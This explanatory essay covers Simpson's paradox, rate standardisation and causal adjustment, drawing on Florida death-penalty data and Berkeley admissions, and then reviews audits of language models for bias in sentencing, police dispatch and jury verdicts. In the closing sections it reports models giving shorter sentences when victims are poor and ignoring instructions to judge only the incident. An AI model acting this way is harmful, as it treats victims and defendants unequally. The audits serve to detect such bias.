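The +3.0 for Florida is the average of two very different figures, +7.1 with the strata weighted by white suspects' case mix and −1.1 with them weighted by Black suspects' case mix. Which group had the higher rate therefore depends on the weights, so the average is less reliable than it looks. In the data-centre example, the corresponding figures are +8.6 with the old workload and +6.7 with the new one, so their average of +7.6 is a fair summary.

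A three-part version of the method shows this. It starts from one group, here white suspects, and changes one thing at a time. Giving them Black suspects' case mix but keeping their own rates changes their overall rate by −1.19 points. Giving them Black suspects' rates but keeping their own case mix changes it by +7.14. The remaining −8.28 is an *interaction*, the extra effect of changing both together. It is large because Black suspects' cases were mostly in the stratum where their rate was lower than white suspects'. Kitagawa's two-part version adds half of the interaction to each part, so −1.19 becomes −5.3 and +7.14 becomes +3.0.

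*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies both versions to changes in the AI exposure of jobs employers want to fill, and reaches the same conclusion with each. This is a useful check, but the two versions give different conclusions on the Florida data. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide up interactions between factors. This rule from game theory averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. When case mix and rates are the only two factors, it gives the same result as Kitagawa's method, so it has the same weakness here.

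### Standardised rates and the choice of reference

Direct standardisation applies each group's stratum rates to the same reference mix of cases. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the U.S. Census Bureau, describes it as the traditional way to remove the effects of a population's composition. The method dates from 1844. According to Keiding and Clayton, the reformer Edwin Chadwick had compared the health of different districts by average age at death, and the actuary F. G. P. Neison objected that some districts had younger populations. Neison recalculated the figures as though every district had London's age distribution.

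A natural reference for Florida is the mix of victims in all the cases together, 53.4% white and 46.6% Black:

Black suspects: 0.534 × 12.59% + 0.466 × 0.81% = 7.1%

White suspects: 0.534 × 4.89% + 0.466 × 3.41% = 4.2%

On this basis Black suspects had the higher rate, by 2.9 points, whereas the unadjusted rates put them 2.3 points lower. Other reference mixes give other answers:

| Reference mix | White victims | Black suspects | White suspects | Difference |
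|---|---|---|---|---|
| White suspects' cases | 94.6% | 11.95% | 4.81% | +7.14 |
| All cases | 53.4% | 7.10% | 4.20% | +2.90 |
| Half and half | 50.0% | 6.70% | 4.15% | +2.55 |
| Black suspects' cases | 14.2% | 2.48% | 3.62% | −1.14 |

Black suspects have the higher standardised rate when more than about 25% of the victims in the reference mix are white. Below that share, white suspects have the higher rate.

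Each row correctly answers a different question. The last row shows how Black suspects would have fared if Florida had sentenced them at the same rates as white suspects whose victims were of the same race. About 187 of them would have received death sentences, compared with the actual 128. (Demographers call this comparison of observed with expected numbers *indirect standardisation*.) The top row applies Black suspects' rates to white suspects in the same way, which raises the number of death sentences from 236 to about 587. The mix of all cases is a sensible choice for describing the state's courts as a whole, but it is not mathematically more correct than the other mixes.

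Keiding and Clayton report that Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher complained as early as 1915 that different standard populations gave different answers and that any of them would usually be open to objection. Yule warned in 1934 that any summary figure is "of questionable value" when the ratio between two groups' rates varies greatly from stratum to stratum.

How much the choice of reference mix matters depends on the data. In Radelet's 326 cases it barely matters, because the rate for Black defendants is between 4.9 and 5.8 percentage points higher under any mix. In the twelve-year data, the choice determines which group has the higher rate, so a standardised rate cannot replace the four stratum rates used to calculate it.

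### Why an odds ratio can change without confounding

An adjusted odds ratio often differs from the unadjusted one. Researchers commonly take such a change as a sign of confounding, which means that a common cause of the group compared and the outcome has distorted the unadjusted comparison. But an odds ratio can change even when there is no confounding. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 cases in each of two strata:

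| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum 1 | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 4.00 |
| Stratum 2 | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 4.00 |
| Both strata | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 3.45 |

The two groups have identical case mixes, so pooling the strata can't distort the comparison, and the difference stays at 30 percentage points. Yet the odds ratio is 4.00 in each stratum and 3.45 overall. Statisticians call a measure with this property *non-collapsible*. Each group's overall odds come from its average probability, and they differ from the average of its stratum odds because odds do not rise in proportion to probabilities.

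*Rothman diagrams* (Kenah, 2025) plots one group's rate on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, so each stratum is a point. With two strata, every pair of standardised rates lies on the straight line between their points. Points with the same difference in rates also form a straight line, so if two strata have the same difference, every standardised pair has it too. Points with the same odds ratio, other than 1, form a curve. A straight line between two points on that curve runs closer to the line where the rates are equal, so the standardised odds ratio is closer to 1 than the odds ratio the two strata share.

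Kenah's example is a study of smoking and death among women in Newcastle, England. In a model with the same odds ratio for younger and older women, that ratio is estimated at 1.54. Standardising the model's rates to a population with about equal numbers of younger and older women gives an overall odds ratio of 1.23, even though the ratio within each group is still 1.54.

*Making apples from oranges* points out that even in an ideal randomised trial, the odds ratio changes when researchers adjust for something that affects the outcome. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give weights for the strata that make differences and ratios of probabilities collapsible, and show that no such general weights exist for odds ratios.

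A change in the odds ratio is therefore weak evidence of confounding on its own. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* warns that researchers who rely on it may adjust for a variable when there is no confounding. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a more serious complication is that the effect itself may differ between strata, which also changes the estimate on adjustment.

*Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* finds that the shift due to non-collapsibility grows with the effects of both the group and the stratum on the outcome, and is zero if either effect is zero. In Radelet's 326 cases the shift hardly matters. Adjusting for the victim's race moved the odds ratio for Black defendants from 0.85 to 1.55. Applying the regression model's predicted rates to the mix of victims in all 326 cases gives standardised rates of 13.7% for Black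 defendants and 9.4% for white defendants, an odds ratio of about 1.53. Equalising the case mix therefore accounts for the move from 0.85 to 1.53, and non-collapsibility for only the remaining 0.02.

### What standardisation leaves out

Standardising by the victim's race corrects only for differences in the victims' race. It treats all white-victim cases as alike, but in Florida, Black suspects' white-victim cases were felony killings much more often than white suspects' were.

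The police classified the circumstances of 9,170 of the killings. Standardising these by the victim's race alone gives rates of 7.0% for Black suspects and 3.2% for white suspects. Also separating felony killings from other killings, which makes four strata instead of two, lowers the rates to 3.9% and 3.0% and the gap from 3.8 points to 0.9. Dividing the cases further by facts that the police did not record might shrink the gap again or widen it.

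Keiding and Clayton give a much older example of an extra variable reversing a result. In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard compared the number of deaths among doctors in Denmark with the number expected if they had died at the same rates as other Danish men of their age. There were 341 deaths against an expected 301, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But doctors were concentrated in towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate death rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors looked healthier than their neighbours. He advised dividing the data until further division no longer changed the result.

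Following that advice soon leaves too few cases in some strata. Ten yes-or-no facts about a killing create 1,024 strata, and Baldus's team recorded hundreds of facts about each Georgia case. Many strata would contain defendants of only one race, or nobody at all. If no white suspect in Florida had been accused of killing a Black person, there would be no rate to multiply by 46.6%, and white suspects' standardised rate could not be calculated. A stratum with only a few cases is also a problem, because those few stand in for many. In the calculation above, each of the 264 white suspects with Black victims counts as almost 18 people, which magnifies any chance variation among them.

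When one group has no cases in a stratum, one solution is to restrict the comparison to strata where both groups have cases, but the result then applies only to those strata. The other is regression, which largely replaced standardisation from the 1960s onward. A regression model can estimate a rate for an empty cell, but only by assuming that the pattern in the other cells holds there too.

To test that assumption on the Florida table, suppose the records of white suspects with Black victims had been lost. A logistic regression on the other three cells, using only the races of suspect and victim, would predict a death-sentence rate of 0.3% for the missing cell, or fewer than one death sentence among the 264 lost records. The actual number was nine, or 3.4%. Using the prediction would have put white suspects' standardised rate at 2.7% instead of 4.2%, and the remaining data would not have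 revealed the error.

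## Which figure answers the question, the overall rate or the rate within victim groups?

Standardisation removes a difference in case mix, but a table of counts cannot show whether removing it is right. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), demonstrates this with an imaginary drug, which 40 of 80 patients took:

| Recoveries | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
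| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks helpful overall, yet both men and women did worse with it than without it. Melvin Novick, who wrote about such cases with fellow statistician Dennis Lindley, spelled out the ridiculous advice that seems to follow, which is that doctors should give the drug only to patients whose sex they don't know.

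### One table, two causal diagrams

The separate figures for men and women are the right ones here. Men recovered more often than women with or without the drug, and they were also more likely to take it. Sex is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause of the group compared and the outcome. As a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects:

drug ← sex → recovery, and drug → recovery

If both groups had been half men and half women, 40% would have recovered with the drug and 50% without it, so the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 10 points. Pearl proves that a drug that harms both men and women can't help patients as a whole, provided it doesn't change the proportions of men and women.

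Now suppose that the same counts describe blood pressure. The "men" are patients whose blood pressure was low after the treatment period, and the "women" are those whose blood pressure was high. Of the 40 patients who took the drug, 30 had low blood pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 who did not. If the drug caused that difference, blood pressure is a *mediator*, a variable through which one thing affects another:

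drug → blood pressure → recovery, and drug → recovery

The overall figures are now the right ones, as long as nothing else influenced who took the drug. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 points overall. Lowering blood pressure adds 20 points, because it moves half the patients from a group with a 30% recovery rate to one with a 70% rate, and the drug's other effects subtract 10. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out the main way the drug works.

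Either diagram can produce any set of numbers that the other can, so no statistical test on these three variables can distinguish them. The choice between the overall and within-group rates also depends on which effect one wants to know. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs its total effect, while a chemist looking for side effects might want the part that doesn't pass through blood pressure. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020) says the resolution of the paradox depends on both the causal model and the kind of effect in question.

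Pearl's rule for choosing is the *back-door criterion*. Under this rule, a researcher estimating the total effect of a supposed cause on an outcome should adjust for a variable only if it is not an effect of that cause and it blocks every non-causal path between the two. A non-causal path has an arrow pointing into the supposed cause, as in drug ← sex → recovery.

Adjusting for everything that came before the treatment can still give the wrong answer, because some of those variables may be *colliders*. A collider is a variable that two others both cause, and adjusting for it can create an association between variables that are otherwise unrelated. Two coin tosses are independent, but anyone who knows that at least one coin landed tails can learn about the second coin by looking at the first. In a diagram by Pearl, adjusting for five variables one after another can reverse the result every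 time, and the right answer alternates between the pooled and the divided data. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) studies repeated reversals through plane geometry and raises the concern that more data could just lead to more contradictory conclusions. Westergaard's advice to keep dividing the data until the result stops changing is therefore unsafe without some knowledge of what causes what.

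### Three questions about capital cases

In the death-penalty tables, the victim's race looks more like a mediator, though people often loosely call it a confounder. The victim's race does not cause the defendant's race. If anything, the defendant's race affects who the victim is likely to be, because people mostly live among others of their own race.

For a study of prosecutors and juries, however, adjusting for the victim's race is still reasonable. By the time a prosecutor opens a case file, the defendant's and victim's races are both fixed. If the same file had named a defendant of another race, the victim would have been the same person. The two races are correlated across files because of where people live and whom they meet, not because of anything the prosecutor does. The back-door criterion allows adjustment for a variable on a back-door path like this one, even if that variable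 is not the common cause.

Whether to adjust then depends on which of three questions one is asking.

The rates within victim groups are the starting point for judging whether courts treated similar cases alike, whoever the defendant was. In Florida's twelve-year data, Black suspects had the higher rate when the victim was white and the lower rate when the victim was Black. Those rates still need adjustment for differences between the killings, especially accompanying felonies.

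The overall rate, the number of people sent to death row per hundred suspects of each race, shows how much outcomes differed in total between Black and white defendants. It was nearly twice as high for white suspects. This is poor evidence that courts favoured Black defendants, because most people accused of killing Black victims were Black, so placing a low value on those victims' lives would lower the overall rate for Black suspects.

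**Did courts punish killings of Black people less?** Answering this requires comparing cases by the victim's race and adjusting for the suspect's race. If Florida's white-victim and Black-victim cases had each had the same racial mix of suspects as all the cases combined, 8.8% of the white-victim cases and 2.1% of the Black-victim cases would have ended in a death sentence. Radelet and Pierce's regression, which also adjusted for felonies and other circumstances, still gave an odds ratio of 3.42 for a death sentence in white-victim cases compared with Black-victim cases.

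If researchers adjust for the victim's race and then report only the comparison between defendants, they leave out how sentencing differs by the victim's race. Suppose a state imposes death in 10% of white-victim cases and never in Black-victim cases, whatever the defendant's race. Black and white defendants would have identical rates within each victim group, so the adjusted difference between them would be zero, and a report that gave only this figure would show no racial disparity. With Florida's case mixes, the overall rates would be 9.5% for white defendants and 1.4% for Black defendants, which would look like bias against white people. Neither comparison would show that the state had no death sentences for the killers of Black victims.

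*Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) uses the victim's race in a death-penalty table to demonstrate a reversal in the comparison between Black and white defendants. *Bayesian model selection for linear regression* (2015) tests the effect of the victim's race directly. Using figures from Radelet's 326 cases, it compares four hypotheses about the chance of a death sentence: that neither race affects it, that only the victim's does, that only the defendant's does, or that both do. The hypothesis that only the victim's race matters was the most probable, given the prior assumptions. The method favours simpler hypotheses when data are scarce, so the result doesn't rule out a smaller effect of the defendant's race.

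### Berkeley's admissions

The 1973 admissions figures from Berkeley have a similar structure. These are the six largest majors:

| Major | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, standardise these rates to the mix of majors among all 4,526 applicants. This changes the men's rate from 44% to 39% and the women's from 30% to 43%. The women's advantage comes entirely from major A, where each of the 108 women counts for more than eight applicants. Without that major, the standardised rates are 32.7% for men and 32.8% for women. There is therefore little sign of a general preference for women, and none of the large preference for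 men that the overall rates suggest.

At Berkeley, an applicant's sex influenced the choice of major, which in turn influenced the chance of admission, so the major is a mediator. As *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) explains, a comparison within majors measures only the direct path from sex to admission, and including or excluding the path through the major can lead to opposite conclusions about discrimination. The rates within majors better show whether admissions committees favoured men. The overall rates show that women who applied were less likely to get in.

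The usual objection to dividing the data is that the choice of major may itself reflect discrimination. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell, who published the figures in 1975, largely cleared the committees but thought that women's upbringing and schooling had steered them into crowded and poorly funded fields. The university could also have discouraged women from applying to a department, for example if the department had a reputation for treating women badly or advertised itself in a way that put them off. A comparison within majors would not detect this.

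Courts have sometimes treated a mediator as the means of discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, argued in 1970, an electricity company required a high school diploma for its better jobs, and Black people were less likely than white people to have one. A comparison among people with diplomas would have made the company look fair, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the requirement because it shut out Black workers and served no business need.

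Even the direct path is hard to measure from this table, which has no data on qualifications. If the women who applied to mostly male departments were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates would suggest bias against the women. The statistician William Kruskal raised another difficulty with Bickel, which is that an applicant's state of residence might affect both the choice of major and the chance of admission. The major would then be a collider, and comparing men and women within majors could create a misleading association between sex and admission.

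Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, conclude from the Berkeley admissions data that no level of aggregation is better in itself. That is right if the purpose of the figures is unspecified. But for judging whether committees favoured men, the rates within majors are clearly more useful, despite their defects.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tests language models on a similar puzzle. Department A admits a smaller share of its applicants than Department B overall, but a larger share of both its science applicants and its humanities applicants. The model must say whether A is less fair. The expected answer is to reject that conclusion and recommend comparing rates within relevant groups of applicants. Rejecting the conclusion is correct because the overall rates don't support it, but the recommendation also assumes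 that neither department discouraged some kinds of applicant from applying.

Nobody at Berkeley is wronged merely because one major is harder to enter than another, so it is reasonable to treat the differences between majors as background. In the Florida capital cases, however, the difference between victim groups may itself be an injustice to the victims and to the people who lived near them.

### Who gets into the table

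A table can include only the cases that reached the stage where counting began. If earlier decisions depended on race, those decisions affect the table's figures. Buyl and De Bie give the example of predictive policing software that learns from arrest records. When police watch one group more closely, they arrest its members more often for the same behaviour, so the records are a biased measure of who commits crimes.

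In capital cases, the distortion can reverse a comparison. Suppose there are 100 killings of white people and 100 of Black people, and half of each group are especially brutal. Prosecutors indict the suspect in every white-victim case but only in the 50 brutal Black-victim cases. Juries ignore race and impose death in 20% of the brutal cases and 4% of the others. The death-sentence rate among indicted suspects is 12% for white victims and 20% for Black victims, but the rate per killing is 12% for white victims and 10% for Black victims. A researcher who looked only at indicted suspects would conclude that the state punished the killers of Black people more severely, although half of those killers never faced a possible death sentence.

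Adding brutality to the analysis would correct the finding about juries, since the rate in brutal cases is 20% for both groups of victims, but it would still provide no information about the prosecutors. In Radelet's Florida data, cases with white victims had a death-sentence rate 2.6 times as high per homicide, but only about 1.6 times as high per indictment.

The right set of cases to start from depends on whose decisions are in question. For juries, it is the cases that reached a jury. For a state's whole system of punishment, it is the killings, including the unsolved ones if the police may have put less effort into some victims' cases than others.

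### Choosing a partition to get a reversal

The opposite danger is dividing the data until the desired answer appears. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox* (Percus and Percus, 2008) shows that one can always split a comparison between two groups into two parts that each reverse the overall result.

Their construction is simple. Suppose a university admits 41 of 100 men and 29 of 100 women. To make the gap vanish, choose one rate below 29%, such as 20%, and one above 41%, such as 50%. Then put 30 men and 70 women in a part with the 20% rate, and the other 70 men and 30 women in a part with the 50% rate:

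Men: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 50% = 41%

Women: 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 50% = 29%

Men and women now have equal rates within each part. A slightly different split would put women ahead in both. Anyone who knows the outcomes can split people this way first and then look for a description of the two parts, which Percus and Percus call "perhaps an effective strategy in litigation".

A genuine variable can allow the same freedom if its boundaries are vague. In another of their examples, 90% of patients recover at hospital A and 80% at hospital B, but B does better both among patients who arrived in good condition (98.3% to A's 96.7%) and among those who arrived in poor condition (52.5% to 30%). If "good condition" has no fixed definition, someone who wants B to come out ahead can draw the line where it helps B most.

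Pooling can also be abused. A drug called Xinlay failed to beat a placebo in two separate trials but did better than the placebo in the pooled data, so its maker asked regulators to combine the trials. The regulators' panel refused to do so.

Percus and Percus calculate the maximum statistical significance of a manufactured reversal, which depends on the data. Significance tests are weak protection against such reversals because the usual tests assume that the analyst chose the partition before looking at the outcomes. It is safer to fix the partition in advance or test it on new data. The victim's race does well by this standard, since it separates high death-sentence rates from low ones in both Florida and Georgia.

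*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that automatically searches many possible partitions of the data for reversals. In real datasets, between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals were redundant, for instance because two variables divided the records in exactly the same way. The count also includes cases where a difference vanishes within the strata, which are not strictly Simpson reversals. A long list of reversals from such a search is therefore weak evidence of anything, because it may repeat one pattern many times and the search cannot determine which variables should be adjusted for.

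*De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) adds causes to the search and separates two patterns that people often lump together as Simpson's paradox. One comes from unequal case mixes. In a study of a job-training programme, participants earned more than non-participants among both Black and non-Black people, but less overall, because Black people had lower incomes and were more likely to join. The other comes from effects that differ between groups, as when training helps older people and harms younger ones, which can produce a partial reversal.

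Their algorithm builds a tree by splitting the data, first to make participants and non-participants more alike, and then to find subgroups in which the best treatment differs. Apart from the uncertainty in its smallest cell, Radelet's first Florida table shows only the kind of imbalance that the first splits correct. The twelve-year table also shows differences between subgroups, so no single standardised figure sums it up.

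The tree cannot show whether to adjust. Teng and Lin assume that the user supplies only suitable variables, such as confounders, and they leave out colliders. If a user supplied a mediator by mistake, the algorithm could remove part of the effect the user wanted to measure.

### Which controls are legitimate

Much of the argument about discrimination is over which factors to control for. In a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the economist Peter Arcidiacono estimated for the plaintiffs that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 36% chance if he had been white and otherwise the same. David Card, the economist on Harvard's side, controlled for a different set of factors that included interview performance, and the disparity disappeared. Leaving out the interviews creates a false disparity if they measured real differences between applicants, but including them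 hides a real one if the interviewers were biased against Asian-American applicants.

The argument for controlling for many facts is that decision-makers are entitled to consider relevant ones. The law treats a killing during a robbery as worse than many other killings, so if a comparison ignores robberies, some of the difference due to the crimes will appear to be due to race. The objection is that some of these facts are themselves products of unequal treatment. Prosecutors have discretion over the felony label, and people from heavily policed neighbourhoods acquire longer criminal records for the same conduct.

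Some critics go further and reject the idea of changing race while everything else stays the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) describes the philosopher Lily Hu's objection to a well-known experiment in which employers received identical résumés under names that suggested different races. In Hu's view, nobody can change a person's race without affecting their other characteristics, because those characteristics are part of what race means in society.

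Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that both sides wrongly assume a causal effect must hold everything else equal. Leavitt's example is a prosecutor reading an arrest file. One comparison is between a Black and a white suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Another is between a Black suspect arrested in Brownsville and a white suspect arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, since those places are more typical of each group. Both are well-defined comparisons of how the prosecutor would respond to two files, and the same randomised experiment can measure both.

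The choice can change the finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters and a Spanish-language campaign. Voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits were held equal, but they showed a clear preference when those traits varied as they typically do between ethnic groups.

Leavitt argues persuasively that this is a choice about what to measure, which can't be settled by statistics. But the capital cases show a risk in letting all other factors vary with the defendant's race. Defendants' victims are typically of their own race, so a comparison between typical Black and white defendants would resemble Florida's overall rates. It would show courts treating Black defendants more leniently, and much of that leniency would come from the lower penalty for killing Black people. For anyone concerned with how courts treat defendants,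 the victim's race is worth controlling for, as long as its own effect is reported beside the result.

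## Do language models judge a case differently according to who the victim is?

Court records contain only the cases that happened to come up, so anyone who compares defendants has to decide which differences to adjust for. With a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a researcher can instead write the case, change one fact about the victim and ask the model to sentence the defendant again. Tests of this kind on Chinese judgments show that many models give different sentences depending on facts such as the victim's ethnicity or savings. There is much less evidence about the victim's race in American cases, and the victim-race effect among human prosecutors and juries can't substitute for it, because a model may not behave as they did.

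### How a counterfactual audit works

The usual method is a *counterfactual audit*, a test that changes one attribute in an otherwise identical case and records whether the AI system's answer changes. The auditor starts with a description of a case, finds the words that convey the attribute, such as "the victim is a man", and writes a second version that differs only in those words. The model gets each version in a separate conversation, so it can't compare the two. Models sometimes answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the auditor needs many runs, many cases or both. Finally, the auditor averages the difference between the two answers over all the cases.

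This design holds the case mix fixed. If an auditor submits 1,000 cases with a male victim and then the same 1,000 with a female victim, both groups contain the same robberies, evidence and criminal records, so a Simpson reversal between them is impossible. The design also removes confounding by other features of the case, such as the kind of crime, which may be correlated with the victim's sex in real cases.

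An audit's result applies only to the attribute that the auditor changes. If a model recommends shorter sentences when the victim is Black, regardless of the defendant's race, an audit that changes only the defendant's race will not detect this bias.

An average can also hide an effect of the attribute that the test varies, such as the defendant's race. A model might give Black defendants a sentence one year longer than white defendants when the victim is white, and one year shorter when the victim is Black. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds of case, the average difference is zero.

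Leaving the victim's race out of the case description may distort an audit. A model could have learned from its training text that most killings are within one race. Changing the defendant from white to Black might then also change the race the model assumes for the victim, and the audit would measure the combined effect of the defendant's race and the victim's. This is a conjecture about how models work, but an auditor can avoid the problem by stating the victim's race in every version.

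### Victims and defendants in Chinese judgments

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on victims. Its test set, JudiFair, inserts statements about 65 attributes, with 161 possible values in total, into real Chinese criminal judgments. Eleven of the attributes describe the victim, and the same eleven describe the defendant. The others concern the lawyers, the judge, the court's procedure, and the time and place of the crime. Each attribute has 1,100 judgments, each written out with every possible value of that attribute, which gives 161 × 1,100 = 177,100 case versions. The researchers excluded crimes where the law makes an attribute relevant, as it does the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

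They tested 16 models, all released between January 2024 and January 2025. The instructions told each model to act as a judge and give a prison term in months. Fifteen of the models ran at a *temperature* of zero, the setting that makes answers least random. For each attribute and model, the researchers then fitted a regression:

ln(sentence + 1) = case effect + α × attribute + error

The case effect (a *fixed effect* in statistics) is a separate constant for each judgment. It accounts for everything the versions of that judgment share, so α reflects only the differences between them. Because the regression uses the logarithm of the sentence, α is roughly a percentage change, so a value of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer.

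In 14 of the 15 models, more attributes had a statistically significant effect than chance would explain. Phi 4 had the most, with 39 of the 65. Hu and colleagues summarise these results in broad categories that combine victims with defendants, but their detailed tables allow a separate count for each. In eleven of the models, the victim's attributes affected sentences nearly as often as the defendant's, with significant effects in 52 of 121 tests (43%) compared with 57 of 121 (47%). Chance alone would produce about 15%, since the threshold was 10% and some attributes had several values to test.

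The directions are more informative than the totals. This table counts how many of those eleven models gave significantly longer or shorter sentences when the victim, or the defendant, had the attribute on the left:

| Attribute | Victim: longer | Victim: shorter | Defendant: longer | Defendant: shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | 7 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Foreign, not Chinese | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
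| Female, not male | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| No savings, not a million yuan | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Unemployed, not a manual worker | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Less than senior high school | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered in another province | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

About one of the eleven models would show a significant result by chance for each attribute of each party, so three significant results are weak evidence. Seven in one direction and none in the other are much stronger evidence, although the models are not fully independent because they probably learned from much of the same text.

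The clearest victim effect is for ethnicity. Seven models gave sentences 1.7% to 7.8% longer when the victim belonged to an ethnic minority, which adds about one to five months to a five-year sentence. No model gave significantly shorter ones. But in Florida and Georgia, people who killed Black victims were less likely to receive a death sentence. The two results concern different minorities, crimes and punishments, so the Chinese result is a poor guide to how a model would treat a Black victim in an American homicide. It is still a reason not to assume that models reproduce the human pattern.

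The figures for poorer victims are more troubling. Six models gave shorter sentences when the victim had no savings, by as much as 8% for Glm 4 Flash, while two gave longer ones. The few significant effects for victims who were unemployed, had less schooling or came from another province were also mostly toward shorter sentences. One would expect the same theft to count as more serious when the victim has nothing to fall back on, so the models that gave shorter sentences seem to give less weight to harm suffered by people of lower status.

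The defendant figures need more caution because, unlike the victim figures, some of them contradict the paper's text. Hu and colleagues write that where the defendant's gender matters, models generally treat women more leniently, as human courts do, but their tables show the reverse in six of these eleven models. The same six are the ones that give minority defendants shorter sentences, so a coding error in those models could have reversed both results.

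These effects are small compared with the models' general inaccuracy. The recommended sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, so the models would have been poor judges even without bias. A small effect is still unfair, though, if it consistently falls on the same people.

The wording of the inserted statements may also matter. A real case file rarely mentions that a victim is bisexual or has no savings, so a model may treat such a fact as relevant because it is stated. This information would usually appear indirectly, through an address, a job or a description of the home, and the effect could then be weaker or stronger.

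JudiFair changes one attribute at a time, so it never varies the defendant's and victim's ethnicity together. It can show that sentences are longer on average when the victim is from a minority, but not whether this effect depends on the defendant's ethnicity. The list of prompts also includes the victim's race (Black, White or Asian), but this attribute is outside the main 65 and does not appear in the tables of significant results.

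### Emergency calls to the police

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eleven more recent models, shows how opposite effects cancel out. The models read transcripts of invented emergency calls and gave each a priority level from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (an immediate danger that requires specialists). There were 15 pairs of calls, five each for race, gender and religious appearance, in English and in Mandarin Chinese. Each model rated every call 30 times in each language, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

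The race calls changed only the description of the suspect. In one version the caller described the suspect as a Black man, and in the other the caller didn't mention race, so the comparison isn't between a Black suspect and a white one.

The description made no significant difference on average in three of the five scenarios (a bicycle theft, a street fight and a stabbing in a park). It had opposite effects in the other two. When the caller reported a drunk and aggressive man outside a bar, describing him as Black raised the average priority by 0.12 of a level in English. When the caller had just been followed home at night, the same description lowered it by 0.22. The average over all five scenarios is only about −0.03, so a single figure for race would have made the models look almost neutral. Guey and colleagues also report the average size of the differences regardless of direction,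 which was 0.11 in English. This keeps opposite effects from cancelling out, but it overstates the effect somewhat because random variation can only add to it.

The lower priority for a Black suspect is the opposite of what one would expect from a racist stereotype. It may be an over-correction from training meant to reduce racial bias, but the researchers say they can't tell from their data. Their significance tests probably also overstate the certainty of the results. The 30 ratings of each version used only ten different opening and closing phrases, three times each, with the temperature at zero, so they carry less information than 30 independent ratings would.

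Some of the gender calls varied the victim's gender, and in these the effect had a consistent direction. When the person followed home was a woman instead of a man, the average priority rose by 0.27 in English and 0.37 in Mandarin, and none of the eleven models lowered it in either language. The call about a neighbour with bruises also received a higher priority when the neighbour was a woman, by 0.09 in English and 0.20 in Mandarin. In a call about stolen underwear, the victim's gender made a significant difference only in Mandarin.

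These differences show that the models failed to follow their instructions to go only by the incident itself. A human dispatcher, though, might reasonably consider the victim's sex, because a woman followed at night might be in more danger than a man.

The audit found almost no bias in calls about violence in progress, where the average difference across race, gender and religion was 0.015 of a level, compared with 0.21 in more ambiguous calls. This resembles the Georgia data, where the victim's race mattered most in cases of intermediate seriousness. But the audit's five-level scale may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of call. The models put almost every call about violence in progress at level 4, so the scale couldn't register slight differences in urgency between them.

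### Audits that change only the defendant

Most of the other legal audits do not vary the victim. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) asked 20 models to act as jurors in JuryBench, a set of 500 fictional American criminal cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Wu varied the defendant's background, whether the defendant made an emotional statement to the jury, and the political leanings of the twelve simulated jurors, but kept the facts of each case the same, including who the victim was.

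The defendant's statement left most verdicts unchanged, but when it made a difference, it hurt the defendant more often than it helped. Of the 20 models, 15 were harsher on average when given the statement. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, the average change ranged from −0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to +0.59 for Qwen3. The simulated jurors were also more lenient towards defendants from backgrounds like their own, and this match mattered more than other factors did separately.

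JuryBench does not address victims directly, but its finding about matching backgrounds shows that a model's verdict can depend on a combination of two people's attributes, which an audit of either person alone would miss. The combination of defendant and victim attributes might matter in the same way. However, JuryBench can't isolate race because each case compares two whole life stories, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it.

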